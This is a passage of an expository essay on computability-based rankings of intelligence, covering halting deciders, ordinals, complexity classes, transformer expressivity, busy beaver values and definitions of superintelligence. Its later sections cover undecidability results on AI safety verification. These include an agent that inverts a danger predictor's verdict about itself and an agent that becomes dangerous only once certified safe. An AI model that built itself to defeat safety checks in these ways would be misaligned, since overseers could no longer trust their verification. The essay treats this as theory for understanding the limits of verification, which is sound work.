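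A *reflective oracle*, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, addresses both difficulties. It answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with probability greater than q?", where the program may toss coins and call the same oracle. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above q and "no" if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly q. If the program sometimes fails to print anything, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another.

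The oracle's random answers get around the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

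*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that some reflective oracle is limit computable, and that programs cannot rely on a reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use reflective oracles to define a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy. The class also includes the best responses of players who are uncertain which of its strategies their opponents are using. If the oracle is limit computable, then every strategy in the class is limit computable (in Δ2), but some are not computable (not in Δ1).

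When players know the rules of a repeated game, their behaviour eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. For games whose rules the players don't know, Wyeth and colleagues use agents that explore more. Such an agent occasionally picks an environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were the real one. Over time, the probability that each agent's strategy is close to the best response tends to 1.

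A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is at the same level of computability as the environments it considers, so those environments can include other agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent approach to agents that are part of their environment, partly because it has an anytime algorithm. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a related agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own actions but does not treat itself as part of the environment.

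These agents still have unlimited computing time, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how the theory would treat an agent that improves itself. All players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Even with a shared oracle, an ideal agent has no advantage over an equal, so two of them playing matching pennies would each win about half the rounds.

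## Ranking machines that stay within the Turing limit

Burgin's ranking ranks all universal computers with unlimited memory equally, because each can run any program that another can. A finer ranking has to compare something else, such as how many halting questions a program answers, how much a reasoner can prove, or how long a calculation takes.

### Programs that may answer "unknown"

No program decides the halting problem, but a program can answer some halting questions. A *partial halting decider* takes any program p, always stops, and prints "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". It may print "unknown" for any number of programs, but whenever it prints "halts" or "never halts", it must be correct. A simple one runs p for a million steps, then prints "halts" if p has stopped and "unknown" if it hasn't. A better one also checks whether p's state, tape and head position all repeat exactly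 during the run. If they do, p is in a loop, and the decider prints "never halts".

We can rank these deciders by inclusion, comparing the sets of programs they classify. No decider is best, because we can improve on any decider D as follows.

1. Write a program G that runs D on G's own code.
2. Make G halt if D prints "never halts", and loop forever if D prints anything else.
3. If D printed "never halts", G would halt, and if D printed "halts", G would loop. Both answers would be wrong, so D must print "unknown".
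4. G therefore loops forever.

We now know that G never halts, which D can't determine. A new decider, D₁, prints "never halts" for G and copies D for every other program, so it is strictly better than D. The same steps then produce a program G₁ that D₁ can't classify, a better decider D₂, and so on.

All of this depends on D never being wrong. If D mistakenly printed "never halts" for G, then G would halt, and D₁ would make the same mistake. Someone who is only 90% sure that D is reliable can't be any surer of D₁. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem has the same weak point, since the mathematician has to know that the axioms are consistent.

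The improvements don't end even after infinitely many steps. Let D₀ be the original decider, D₁, D₂ and so on its successive improvements, and Gₙ the program that Dₙ can't classify. We can add unused symbols to these programs so that Gₙ is at least n symbols long. A combined decider then takes a program p of length k, checks whether p is one of G₀ to Gₖ, and prints "never halts" if it is. Otherwise it gives the same output as D₀. It always stops, is never wrong, and is better than every Dₙ. But it is still a partial halting decider, so there is a program that it can't classify either.

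Each step adds only one program, which nobody would otherwise care about. Extending a decider to detect a new kind of loop could add infinitely many programs at once, including some that people care about. The number of steps applied to a decider is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness.

### Ordinals and Turing's completeness theorem

*Ordinals* are numbers that continue past the finite ones, so we can use them to number these improvements. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ε₀. The last of these is the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. The combined decider is number ω, and its first improvement is number ω + 1.

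A *computable ordinal* is an ordinal that a program can describe. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a simple scheme in which programs print other programs. A program is a *notation* if everything it prints is also a notation, and it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all those its outputs stand for.

| What the program prints | Ordinal |
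|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The notation for 0 | 1 |
| The notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |
| The notation for ω | ω + 1 |

No program can list exactly the valid notations. Recognising them is in fact harder than any problem in the arithmetical hierarchy.

In 1939 Turing studied what happens if we start with axioms for arithmetic, add the statement that they are consistent, add the statement that the enlarged system is consistent, and continue along the computable ordinals. He proved that for every program that never halts, some system at stage ω + 1 proves that it never halts. In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman proved that adding stronger statements at each stage eventually yields every true statement of arithmetic.

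In these theorems, the answer to each halting question comes from the choice of notation, so the theorems don't provide a way to find it. Turing's proof uses a program that prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on for as long as a given program p keeps running, and prints something invalid if p ever halts. The printing program is a valid notation for ω only if p never halts, so anyone who knows that it is valid already knows that p never halts.

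### Measuring a reasoner by the ordinals it knows

Alexander uses computable ordinals to grade idealised reasoners. He imagines leaving an agent in an empty room to list everything it knows, forever. He considers only agents whose lists contain no falsehoods and could be the output of a Turing machine. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. For example, an agent that knows notations for all the finite ordinals but no infinite one is at level ω.

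Alexander chose ordinals because each big jump requires noticing a pattern and generalising it. Someone who has written programs for ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3 could continue one step at a time, or could see the pattern and write a program for ω·2. He conjectures that each big jump takes more intelligence than the one before.

Ordinals can also rank a designer above an endless series of agents it builds, each much more intelligent than the last. If scores were ordinary numbers and each agent scored at least 1 higher than the last, the series would eventually overtake the designer. With ordinals, the agents can be at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on while the designer is at level ω.

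Alexander's main theorem is that an agent A has a higher level than any agent B that it *totally endorses*. Roughly, this means that A knows a program that lists B's knowledge and also knows that B believes nothing false. A can then describe a program that prints every notation B knows. Since A knows that these are all valid, it knows that the new program is a notation too. This notation stands for exactly B's level, so A's level must be higher. Levels are ordinals, which can't keep decreasing forever, so there is no infinite series of agents in which each totally endorses the next.

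Alexander applies this to the idea that machines will design ever more intelligent machines. A designer presumably knows its creation's code and would try to ensure that the creation believes no mathematical falsehoods. If the designer knows it has succeeded, the creation ranks below it. Alexander allows an exception when two designers each write half of the code and keep their half secret from the other. He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

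The exception is much broader than that, because designers can make a truthful machine without *knowing* that it is truthful. A mathematician who is unsure whether a powerful new axiom is true can still write a program that lists its consequences. If the axiom is true, the program may know larger ordinals than the mathematician does. Engineers who train a neural network likewise have its complete code but no proof that all its assertions are correct.

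An agent can know a large ordinal without insight. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that ε₀ is an ordinal because its maths professor said so. That agent ranks above one that worked out every step as far as ω² by itself and stopped there. The levels also don't measure speed or any knowledge that doesn't lead to ordinals. Alexander accepts that some very intelligent people have never heard of ordinals.

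### Hibbard's contests between predictors and evaders

Bill Hibbard looked for a scale on which hard tasks count for more, whereas Legg and Hutter's score gives more weight to easy environments. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, he arranges environments in increasingly difficult sets and grades an agent by the most difficult set it can pass.

*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* models the agent as a predictor playing against an *evader*. In each round the predictor guesses which bit the evader will choose, and both can see all the earlier rounds. The predictor beats the evader if its guesses are all correct from some round onwards. Hibbard sorts the evaders by how their running time grows as the game goes on. He takes a list of functions, and level m contains the evaders whose running time eventually stays below the largest of the first m functions. A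 predictor's score is the highest level at which it can beat every evader.

A predictor can beat a whole level by going through a list of all programs with the permitted running time and using the first one that matches the game so far. It rejects each program that makes a mistake, so it eventually settles on one that keeps predicting correctly. But an evader can simulate the predictor and choose the opposite bit, which takes only slightly longer than running the predictor. A predictor that takes about n² steps in round n therefore can't beat every evader that takes up to n³ steps, and predictors need more computing time to reach higher scores.

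*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, by Alexander and Hibbard, separates the general idea behind this ranking from the list of functions it uses. The idea is to grade predictors by the growth rate of the running times of the opponents they can defeat. The list is one somewhat arbitrary way to measure that growth. A predictor that defeats opponents with running times up to n³ can reach level 2 if the list starts n², n³, 2ⁿ, but it fails at level 1 if the list starts with 2ⁿ.

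The paper therefore considers other ways to measure growth, including the "big O" notation of computer science, which ignores constant factors and small values of n. Big O makes the list unnecessary, but it leaves some functions incomparable. For example, let f(n) be n² for even n and n³ for odd n, and let g(n) be n³ for even n and n² for odd n. Neither function stays below any fixed multiple of the other. Ordinals can help here too, because logicians have matched computable ordinals with ever faster-growing functions.

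Early mistakes don't affect the ranking in any of these versions, so a predictor can get the first trillion bits wrong and still beat the evader. Speed doesn't affect it either, so a predictor that takes a century per guess can outrank one that takes a second and is right in every game anyone has time to play.

### What more time and memory add

Computational complexity theory ranks problems by how much time or memory a machine needs to solve them. The class P contains the problems that some Turing machine can decide in at most about nᵏ steps, where n is the length of the question and k is fixed for each problem. Computer scientists often use P as a rough definition of the problems that are feasible to solve.

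Machines with enough extra time can solve more problems. This result is the *time hierarchy theorem*, which goes back to 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. Its usual form concerns Turing machines with several tapes. Let f and g be time limits such that g(n) grows faster than f(n) log f(n), and suppose a machine can compute g(n) within about g(n) steps. Then some problem is decidable within about g(n) steps but not within about f(n).

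For example, machines can solve more problems in n³ steps than in n². Consider questions that consist of a program p followed by any number of 1s. A machine M runs p on the whole question and stops after n³ steps. If p has answered by then, M gives the opposite answer, and otherwise M answers "no". Suppose p never takes more than about n² steps. Simulating p takes M about log n times as many steps as p takes, but if there are enough 1s, M still finishes in time and gives the opposite answer. So no program that takes about n² steps can solve the problem that M solves.

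A more natural example is the halting problem with a deadline, which is to decide whether program p halts within t steps. Running p for t steps settles this, but if t has 20 digits, that can take almost 10²⁰ steps, and the theorem implies that no method solves the problem in polynomial time. Chess on an n-by-n board, with suitably generalised rules, is also outside P.

A similar theorem holds for memory. The class LOGSPACE contains the problems that a machine can decide with about log n squares of working memory, enough to keep track of a few positions in the question but not to copy it. All these problems are in P, because a machine with so little memory has only polynomially many configurations and would loop forever if it repeated one. Nobody has proved that P is larger than LOGSPACE, or settled whether P contains every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

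These classes describe what happens as questions get longer, so they can't rank machines on a fixed, finite set of questions. Ordinary chess, for example, has a fixed board and finitely many positions, so a table with the right move for each position would solve it in almost no time, although nobody could build one that large.

### What transformer networks can compute

Complexity theorists have also worked out which problems can be solved by a *transformer*, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. A transformer splits text into units called tokens and passes them through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from other positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The results depend on how many intermediate tokens, called a *chain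 of thought*, the network can write before it answers.

A transformer that answers immediately is similar to a shallow circuit. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. AC⁰ is defined the same way but without majority gates. It is smaller than TC⁰ because its circuits can't determine whether most bits of a long input are 1.

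The results in the table assume a fixed number of layers. *Softmax* attention, the kind used in practice, gives some weight to every position it can see. *Averaging* attention gives equal weight to the positions that match best and none to the others. Precision is the number of bits used for each number in the calculation. About log n bits means roughly 20 bits for a million tokens.

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Attention | Precision | Problems the networks can solve |
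|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax or averaging | Fixed | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None | Softmax or averaging | About log n bits | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Softmax | About log n bits | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Averaging | About log n bits | Only problems decidable in about n² steps |
| Polynomially many | Averaging | About log n bits | Exactly those in P |
| No limit | Softmax | About log n bits | All those that Turing machines can solve |

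With enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing down the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move at each step. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out from this record which symbol the head is reading. Suppose the machine starts at square 0, writes *a* and moves right, writes *b* and moves right, then writes *c* and moves left. Adding up the moves puts the head at square 1. The machine was last there at its second step, when it wrote *b*, so it now reads *b*.

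A shell game with five cups illustrates the probable difference between transformers that answer immediately and those that write out steps. The problem is to find where the ball ends up after a long list of swaps. A finite automaton can solve it with five states, one for each position of the ball, and so can a transformer that writes down the ball's position after every swap. But the problem is one of the hardest in a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer that has to answer immediately can solve it for lists of every length. Such transformers can do things that finite automata can't, such as checking whether most bits are 1, so the two would then be incomparable in Burgin's ranking.

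Nobody has proved that belief. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ when it states the advantage of intermediate steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta call transformers with a chain of thought strictly more powerful. But they report that transformers without one can solve everything in TC⁰ if the list of numbers representing each token can grow polynomially with the input. For networks of that size, a strict advantage would mean that TC⁰ is smaller than P, which they list as an open question.

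A *looped* transformer can take the extra steps without words, by passing its internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looping can reproduce any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought performs, in the same number of rounds.

All these theorems are about which networks exist when the weights can be chosen freely. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights. They also allow inputs of any length, whereas a real model can only handle text up to a fixed length. The results are therefore most informative about tasks that need many steps in sequence. On such tasks, letting a model write for longer may help more than improving its immediate answers.

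### Busy beaver values that set theory cannot settle

Even a reasoner with unlimited time is limited by its axioms. Suppose a system of axioms proves only true statements of arithmetic and a program can list its proofs. If the axioms could prove every busy beaver value S(n), the longest run of any halting machine with n states, a program could find each value by searching through the proofs. No program can compute S, so the axioms cannot prove every value. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* states this theorem for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) with the axiom of choice.

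We could grade a system by its *threshold*, the smallest n for which it can't prove the value of S(n). BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the threshold of ZF between 6 and 215. It is at least 6 because mathematicians have proved the five-state value, S(5). Their proof checker, Coq (now called Rocq), accepts some proofs that go beyond ZF, but this proof needs only what ZF can express.

The upper limit comes from an explicit machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. It has become much smaller.

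| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 7,910-state machine from *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* works differently and relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman, who has not published the proof. The contributors of the three smallest machines wrote formal proofs for them in Rocq with the help of language models.

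These records measure how compactly people can write a search through proofs, so the true threshold may be far below 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After the six-state lower bounds jumped in June 2025, he suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that it might be as low as 7.

Nobody knows whether ZF can settle the six-state value either. The Russian-language article *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge built a system around the language model Gemini to study the remaining machines. The system found compact arithmetical rules that describe many steps at once for 11 machines that had no documented analysis, and proved the rules in Lean 4, another proof checker. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 halts, so a complete description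 of a machine's behavior can still leave open whether it halts.

A smaller machine doesn't necessarily lower the limit for ZF. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026), quoting the wiki, reports a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. If the post is right about the strength of New Foundations, ZF can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine never halts. Peano arithmetic is weaker than New Foundations and can't prove that the machine never halts, which would put its threshold at 192 states or fewer.

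A single busy beaver value can make weak axioms much stronger. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that Peano arithmetic, with the true value of S(215) added as an axiom, could prove that ZF is consistent. The proof would consist of showing that the 215-state machine, which would halt if ZF were inconsistent, has not halted after S(215) steps and therefore never will. The value plays the same role as the advice in Wiedermann's machines and is equally hard to obtain.

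The threshold is a very coarse measure of what axioms can prove. We can strengthen Peano arithmetic by adding the statement that it is consistent, then strengthen the result in the same way, and so on forever. ZF proves everything that these systems prove, so none of their thresholds can exceed 215. There are infinitely many systems and at most 215 possible thresholds, so infinitely many of the systems must have the same threshold, even though each can prove statements that the one before it cannot.

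## Whether problem classes give superintelligence a meaning

A claim that a machine X is superintelligent could mean any of four things:

1. X solves some problem that no Turing machine can decide.
2. X solves every problem in a named set P that people solve, and at least one problem in P that they don't.
3. X solves every problem in P that people solve, but uses at most 1/k of the time or money, where k is a large number that we choose beforehand.
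4. X has a higher weighted score, Σ wᵢvᵢ(X) > Σ wᵢvᵢ(H), where wᵢ is the weight of task i, and vᵢ(X) and vᵢ(H) are the results of X and of a human on that task, from 0 to 1.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one such weighted score, and its weights depend on the reference machine. Going beyond Turing machines and solving more problems than people can are both comparisons of Burgin's kind, and they are the same if we put no limits on people. If thinking is computation, a person with unlimited time and paper has Turing intelligence, so a machine that solves more problems than that person must decide a problem no Turing machine can. This is the sense in which Wiedermann concluded that machines will never be superintelligent.

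Solving more problems is therefore a separate idea only if we limit people's time, equipment or help. But a time limit changes what P can contain. Nobody can read a trillion-digit number in an hour, so nobody can test every number for primality if each test is limited to an hour. P then has to be a list of questions of limited size. A table could hold all the answers for such a list, so the difference between decidable and undecidable problems disappears.

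### Bostrom's speed, collective and quality forms

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. One is *speed* superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, but much faster. This is the third meaning in the list.

A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, its overall performance across many very general domains must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system. Existing companies therefore don't count, as they didn't under Bostrom's 1998 definition. Combining computers doesn't take them past the Turing limit, because one computer can simulate a thousand by running a step of each in turn. It needs at least a thousand times as many steps, so the group's advantage is speed. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to this chapter of the book, suggests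 that a comparable speed superintelligence could do at least as well as a collective one at anything. It raises diversity of knowledge as a possible exception, but notes that a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. A person with the machine's program and enough time could in principle work through it by hand, so a quality superintelligence solves more problems than people only if people have limited time or don't have its program.

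Bostrom distinguishes *direct reach*, the tasks that each form is good at, from *indirect reach*, which also includes what it could eventually do by creating the other forms. He thinks all three have the same indirect reach. Burgin's ranking also doesn't depend on how a system gets its results, so the three forms rank equally if they all run on ordinary computers.

### Five hard cases

Suppose the test is a finite list of questions, and the human is an expert with ordinary equipment and an hour for each question. Five unusual systems take the test.

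| System | Beyond Turing machines? | Solves more on the test? | Faster on the test? | Higher weighted score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with a universal interpreter and no other programs | no | only if someone supplies programs | only if someone supplies programs | only if someone supplies programs |
| Table that lists the right answer to every question on the test | no | yes, if the expert misses any | yes | yes, if the expert misses any |
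| Person with unlimited paper and time | no | possibly, since the expert has a deadline | no | possibly, since the expert has a deadline |
| Inductive machine that settles the halting problem but never says when it is right | only if settling counts as solving | no | no | no |
| System that beats the expert at everything except one trivial task | no | no | no | yes, unless that task has a very large weight |

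Hardly anyone would call a bare laptop intelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, expects objections to calling an ordinary Linux computer intelligent, and thinks a pocket calculator is plausibly not intelligent, although it is efficient. Whether a machine counts as superintelligent also depends heavily on the problem class P. If P contains only arithmetic, the calculator is superintelligent in the sense of being faster than people.

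The lookup table does well on every measure that a finite test allows, but people usually dismiss it because of its size. A table for all 100-character questions in a 30-character alphabet would need about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ entries, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A table for one particular test, however, can fit on a page. The objection to that table is that somebody else had to find the answers. Testers can guard against this only by using questions that the table's maker has not seen.

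*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". In Legg and Hutter's measure, the environment doesn't change until the agent acts, so a clerk who works through a program by hand gets the same score as the program. Anyone who considers the program more intelligent than the clerk must either count speed or exclude work the clerk does by following someone else's instructions.

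An inductive machine has no advantage on a test with a deadline, because an ordinary computer could run the same simulation until the deadline and print "does not halt" if the simulation hadn't stopped.

The system with one trivial failure meets Bostrom's requirement of superiority in *practically* every field, but it is incomparable with people under Burgin's ranking. If we relax the ranking so that a machine can miss one problem its rival solves, as long as it solves more problems overall, the ranking is no longer transitive. Suppose C solves problems 1 and 2, B solves 1, 3 and 4, and A solves 3, 4, 5 and 6. B beats C because it misses only problem 2, and A beats B because it misses only problem 1. But A doesn't beat C, because it misses both 1 and 2. The relaxed ranking also depends on how we count problems. Failing to count the letters in a word is one failure if we treat it as a single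 problem, but several if each word length is a separate problem. Deciding which failures are trivial means giving problems weights, so a definition that allows for trivial failures becomes a weighted score.

### Finding the program

The bare laptop illustrates the more damaging of two objections to the class-based ranking. A universal machine solves a problem only when someone gives it the right program, and much of what people call intelligence is finding that program. The ranking assumes the machine already has the program, so it doesn't measure the ability to find it.

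One could defend the ranking as an account of limits only, since no amount of ingenuity will produce a program for a problem that no Turing machine can solve. But the ranking then describes what intelligence can't achieve, and doesn't measure who has more of it.

A more ambitious reply is that finding a method is itself a problem, which we can classify like any other. For questions whose answers a program can check, a universal machine needs only one general method, called Levin search after the mathematician Leonid Levin. It runs all programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the available steps, and checks every answer they print. If some program of l bits would find and check a right answer in t steps, the search finds one within about 2ˡ × t steps. Formal proofs are checkable, so a laptop with unlimited memory running this program would eventually prove every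 theorem provable from the usual axioms of mathematics.

The reply succeeds, but it weakens the ranking. For a program of 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰. Because the ranking ignores speed, a mathematician who proves a theorem in a year ranks the same as a search that would take 10³⁰ years. The reply fails where answers can't be checked. By Rice's theorem, no program can determine, in general, whether a candidate program gives the right result on all of infinitely many instances.

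### Finite memory

The other objection is that every physical device has finitely many states. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory stores about 137 billion bits, so the number of possible memory states has about 41 billion digits. Strictly speaking, the laptop is therefore a finite automaton, on the lowest level of Burgin's ranking, like a brain of fixed size.

The finite version can still be very hard. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents in which a language model repeatedly calls programs on a computer and receives the results. They limit how much text the model can take as input, how large each result can be, and how long each program can run. It is then decidable whether the agent will ever call a program from a decidable list of dangerous ones, because we can run the agent until it stops or returns to an earlier state.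 But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Franco and Gershenson call it intractable, and most theorists would agree, although nobody has proved that such problems take more than polynomial time.

A defender of the ranking can answer that Turing machines describe programs, not the hardware that runs them. A program that tests for primes by division works for numbers of any length. If it runs out of memory, we can add more and continue without changing the program. Extending a table of primes, by contrast, requires somebody to calculate the new entries. The defender can therefore call a program universal, or a decider of primality, without claiming that any real laptop has infinite memory.

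Finiteness also doesn't make general questions decidable. For any given amount of memory m, we can decide whether a program halts using at most m. But deciding whether there is any m for which it halts is the halting problem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar point using a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot's. No algorithm can decide every claim about *all* finite cases, even though each case is decidable.

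These replies justify using infinite models, but they also put nearly everything that people want to compare on one level. If extra memory is available, a laptop from 2005, the largest data centre and a person with a notebook all have Turing intelligence. So does a language model with external memory, which Franco and Gershenson note is also universal. Without extra memory, they are all finite automata that differ mainly in size, and a simple counter with enough memory can do something that a brain can't.

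### Better mathematics at the same computational level

Performance can change greatly while the computational level stays the same, as scores on a mathematics benchmark show. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of unpublished problems with known answers, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had reached 98% by September 2026.

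The two scores come from different problem sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 50 problems, two of them public. Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43, again including two public ones. systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, and warns that old and new scores are not necessarily comparable.

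But the correction can't explain most of the rise. o4-mini's 6.3% on 48 problems is three right answers, so even if it had also solved all twelve corrected problems, it would have had at most 15 right out of the 41 private problems in the new set, or 37%. Scores had also risen a long way before the change. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the 20 that OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on those 28 (25%).

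None of this required a higher level of computability. The later models run on ordinary digital computers, and a laptop with enough memory and time could run any of them. A model answers each question by submitting a short Python function that returns the answer, so 41 functions that each just return a stored answer would score 100%. Nobody gave the models those functions, so the benchmark measures how well they find answers, an ability that the class-based ranking leaves out.

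These scores also don't show that a model solves more problems than people do. Every problem in the set has a known solution, so mathematicians as a group have already solved them all, and a model could at best match them. But a model could outscore a single mathematician who has a day for each problem. Wolf says that the problems take experts hours to days, and few experts could cover every subject in the set. Anyone who calls Astra superhuman at this test therefore has to specify which humans they are comparing it with and how much time those humans have.

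### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that the halting problem is one of infinitely many similar problems. His theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "prints 0 for at least one input", rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns a test for the property into a test for halting.

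1. Suppose that a program that never gives any result lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. (In the opposite case, let q be a program that lacks the property, and swap the answers in the last step.)
2. For any program p and input x, write a program M that takes an input y, runs p on x, and then, if that run stops, runs q on y.
3. If p halts on x, M computes the same function as q, so M has the property. If p runs forever, M never gives a result, so M lacks it.
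4. A test that says whether M has the property would therefore say whether p halts on x.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the same construction to argue that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Their program takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then does something harmful. It causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so an algorithm that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem.

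The argument treats harm as a definite event that follows from a program's instructions, but real harm also depends on who reads the output and what they do with it. Franco and Gershenson avoid defining harm. They take one program that everyone agrees is dangerous and count as dangerous every program that computes the same function. Rice's theorem then applies directly. But this also counts a copy of the program that idles for a trillion years before doing anything, even though nobody would live to see its result. If we count only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, we can decide whether it is dangerous by running it for that many steps.

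### One program or every program

Fox stresses that Rice's theorem shows only that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. This is easy to misread as a claim that nobody can decide it for a particular program. How much is undecidable depends on which programs the question covers.

| Question | Is there an algorithm that always answers correctly? |
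|---|---|
| Will this program do harm on this input? | Yes. Either "always print yes" or "always print no" is correct, though we may not know which |
| For any input we choose, will this program do harm on it? | For some programs. There is none for the program that runs T on I and then does harm |
| For any program and input we choose, will the program do harm? | No |

Even for the program in the middle row, some cases are easy to decide. The harmful part never runs if T is a single instruction that repeats forever, and it does run if T stops immediately. The theorem rules out only a single method that decides every case.

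Franco and Gershenson also show how to make any given predictor of danger fail, much as earlier arguments did with halting deciders. Their agent runs the predictor on its own code, then does the opposite of the prediction. But anyone else can find out what this agent will do by running the predictor on it and reversing the answer. The argument therefore shows that every predictor fails on some agent, but not that any single agent makes every predictor fail.

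A method that certifies only some safe agents, and never certifies an unsafe one, has a similar gap. Franco and Gershenson's example is an agent that spends more and more steps checking whether the method has certified it, and requests a dangerous program only if it finds a certificate. If the method certified this agent, the agent would become dangerous and the certificate would be wrong. The method therefore never certifies it, and the agent stays harmless. As with partial halting deciders, we know this only because we assumed the method makes no mistakes.

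The theorem also doesn't rule out guarantees about restricted families of programs. For example, a program always halts if its only loops repeat a number of times fixed before the loop begins. We can recognise such programs by reading their code, although many other programs that always halt don't have this form. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a comparable conclusion about AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a nontrivial standard, and argue that systems should instead be built in a way that guarantees their outputs meet it.

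### Can an algorithm recognise a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we may not know when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because "displays superintelligence" is a nontrivial property and so undecidable by Rice's theorem. Fox objects that they state the theorem too broadly. It covers only properties that two programs must share if they compute the same function. "Has ten states" is a nontrivial property of Turing machines that falls outside the theorem, and anyone can check it by counting the states.

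Fox thinks intelligence is probably not such a property, because it requires reasonable speed. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that gives the same answers as the real one but takes a year to answer each question. People would consider it less intelligent. If he is right, Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether an algorithm could recognise intelligent programs. Such an algorithm might still be impossible. For example, whether a program has n states and halts on every input also depends on how the program is written, and no algorithm can decide this for every n and every program.

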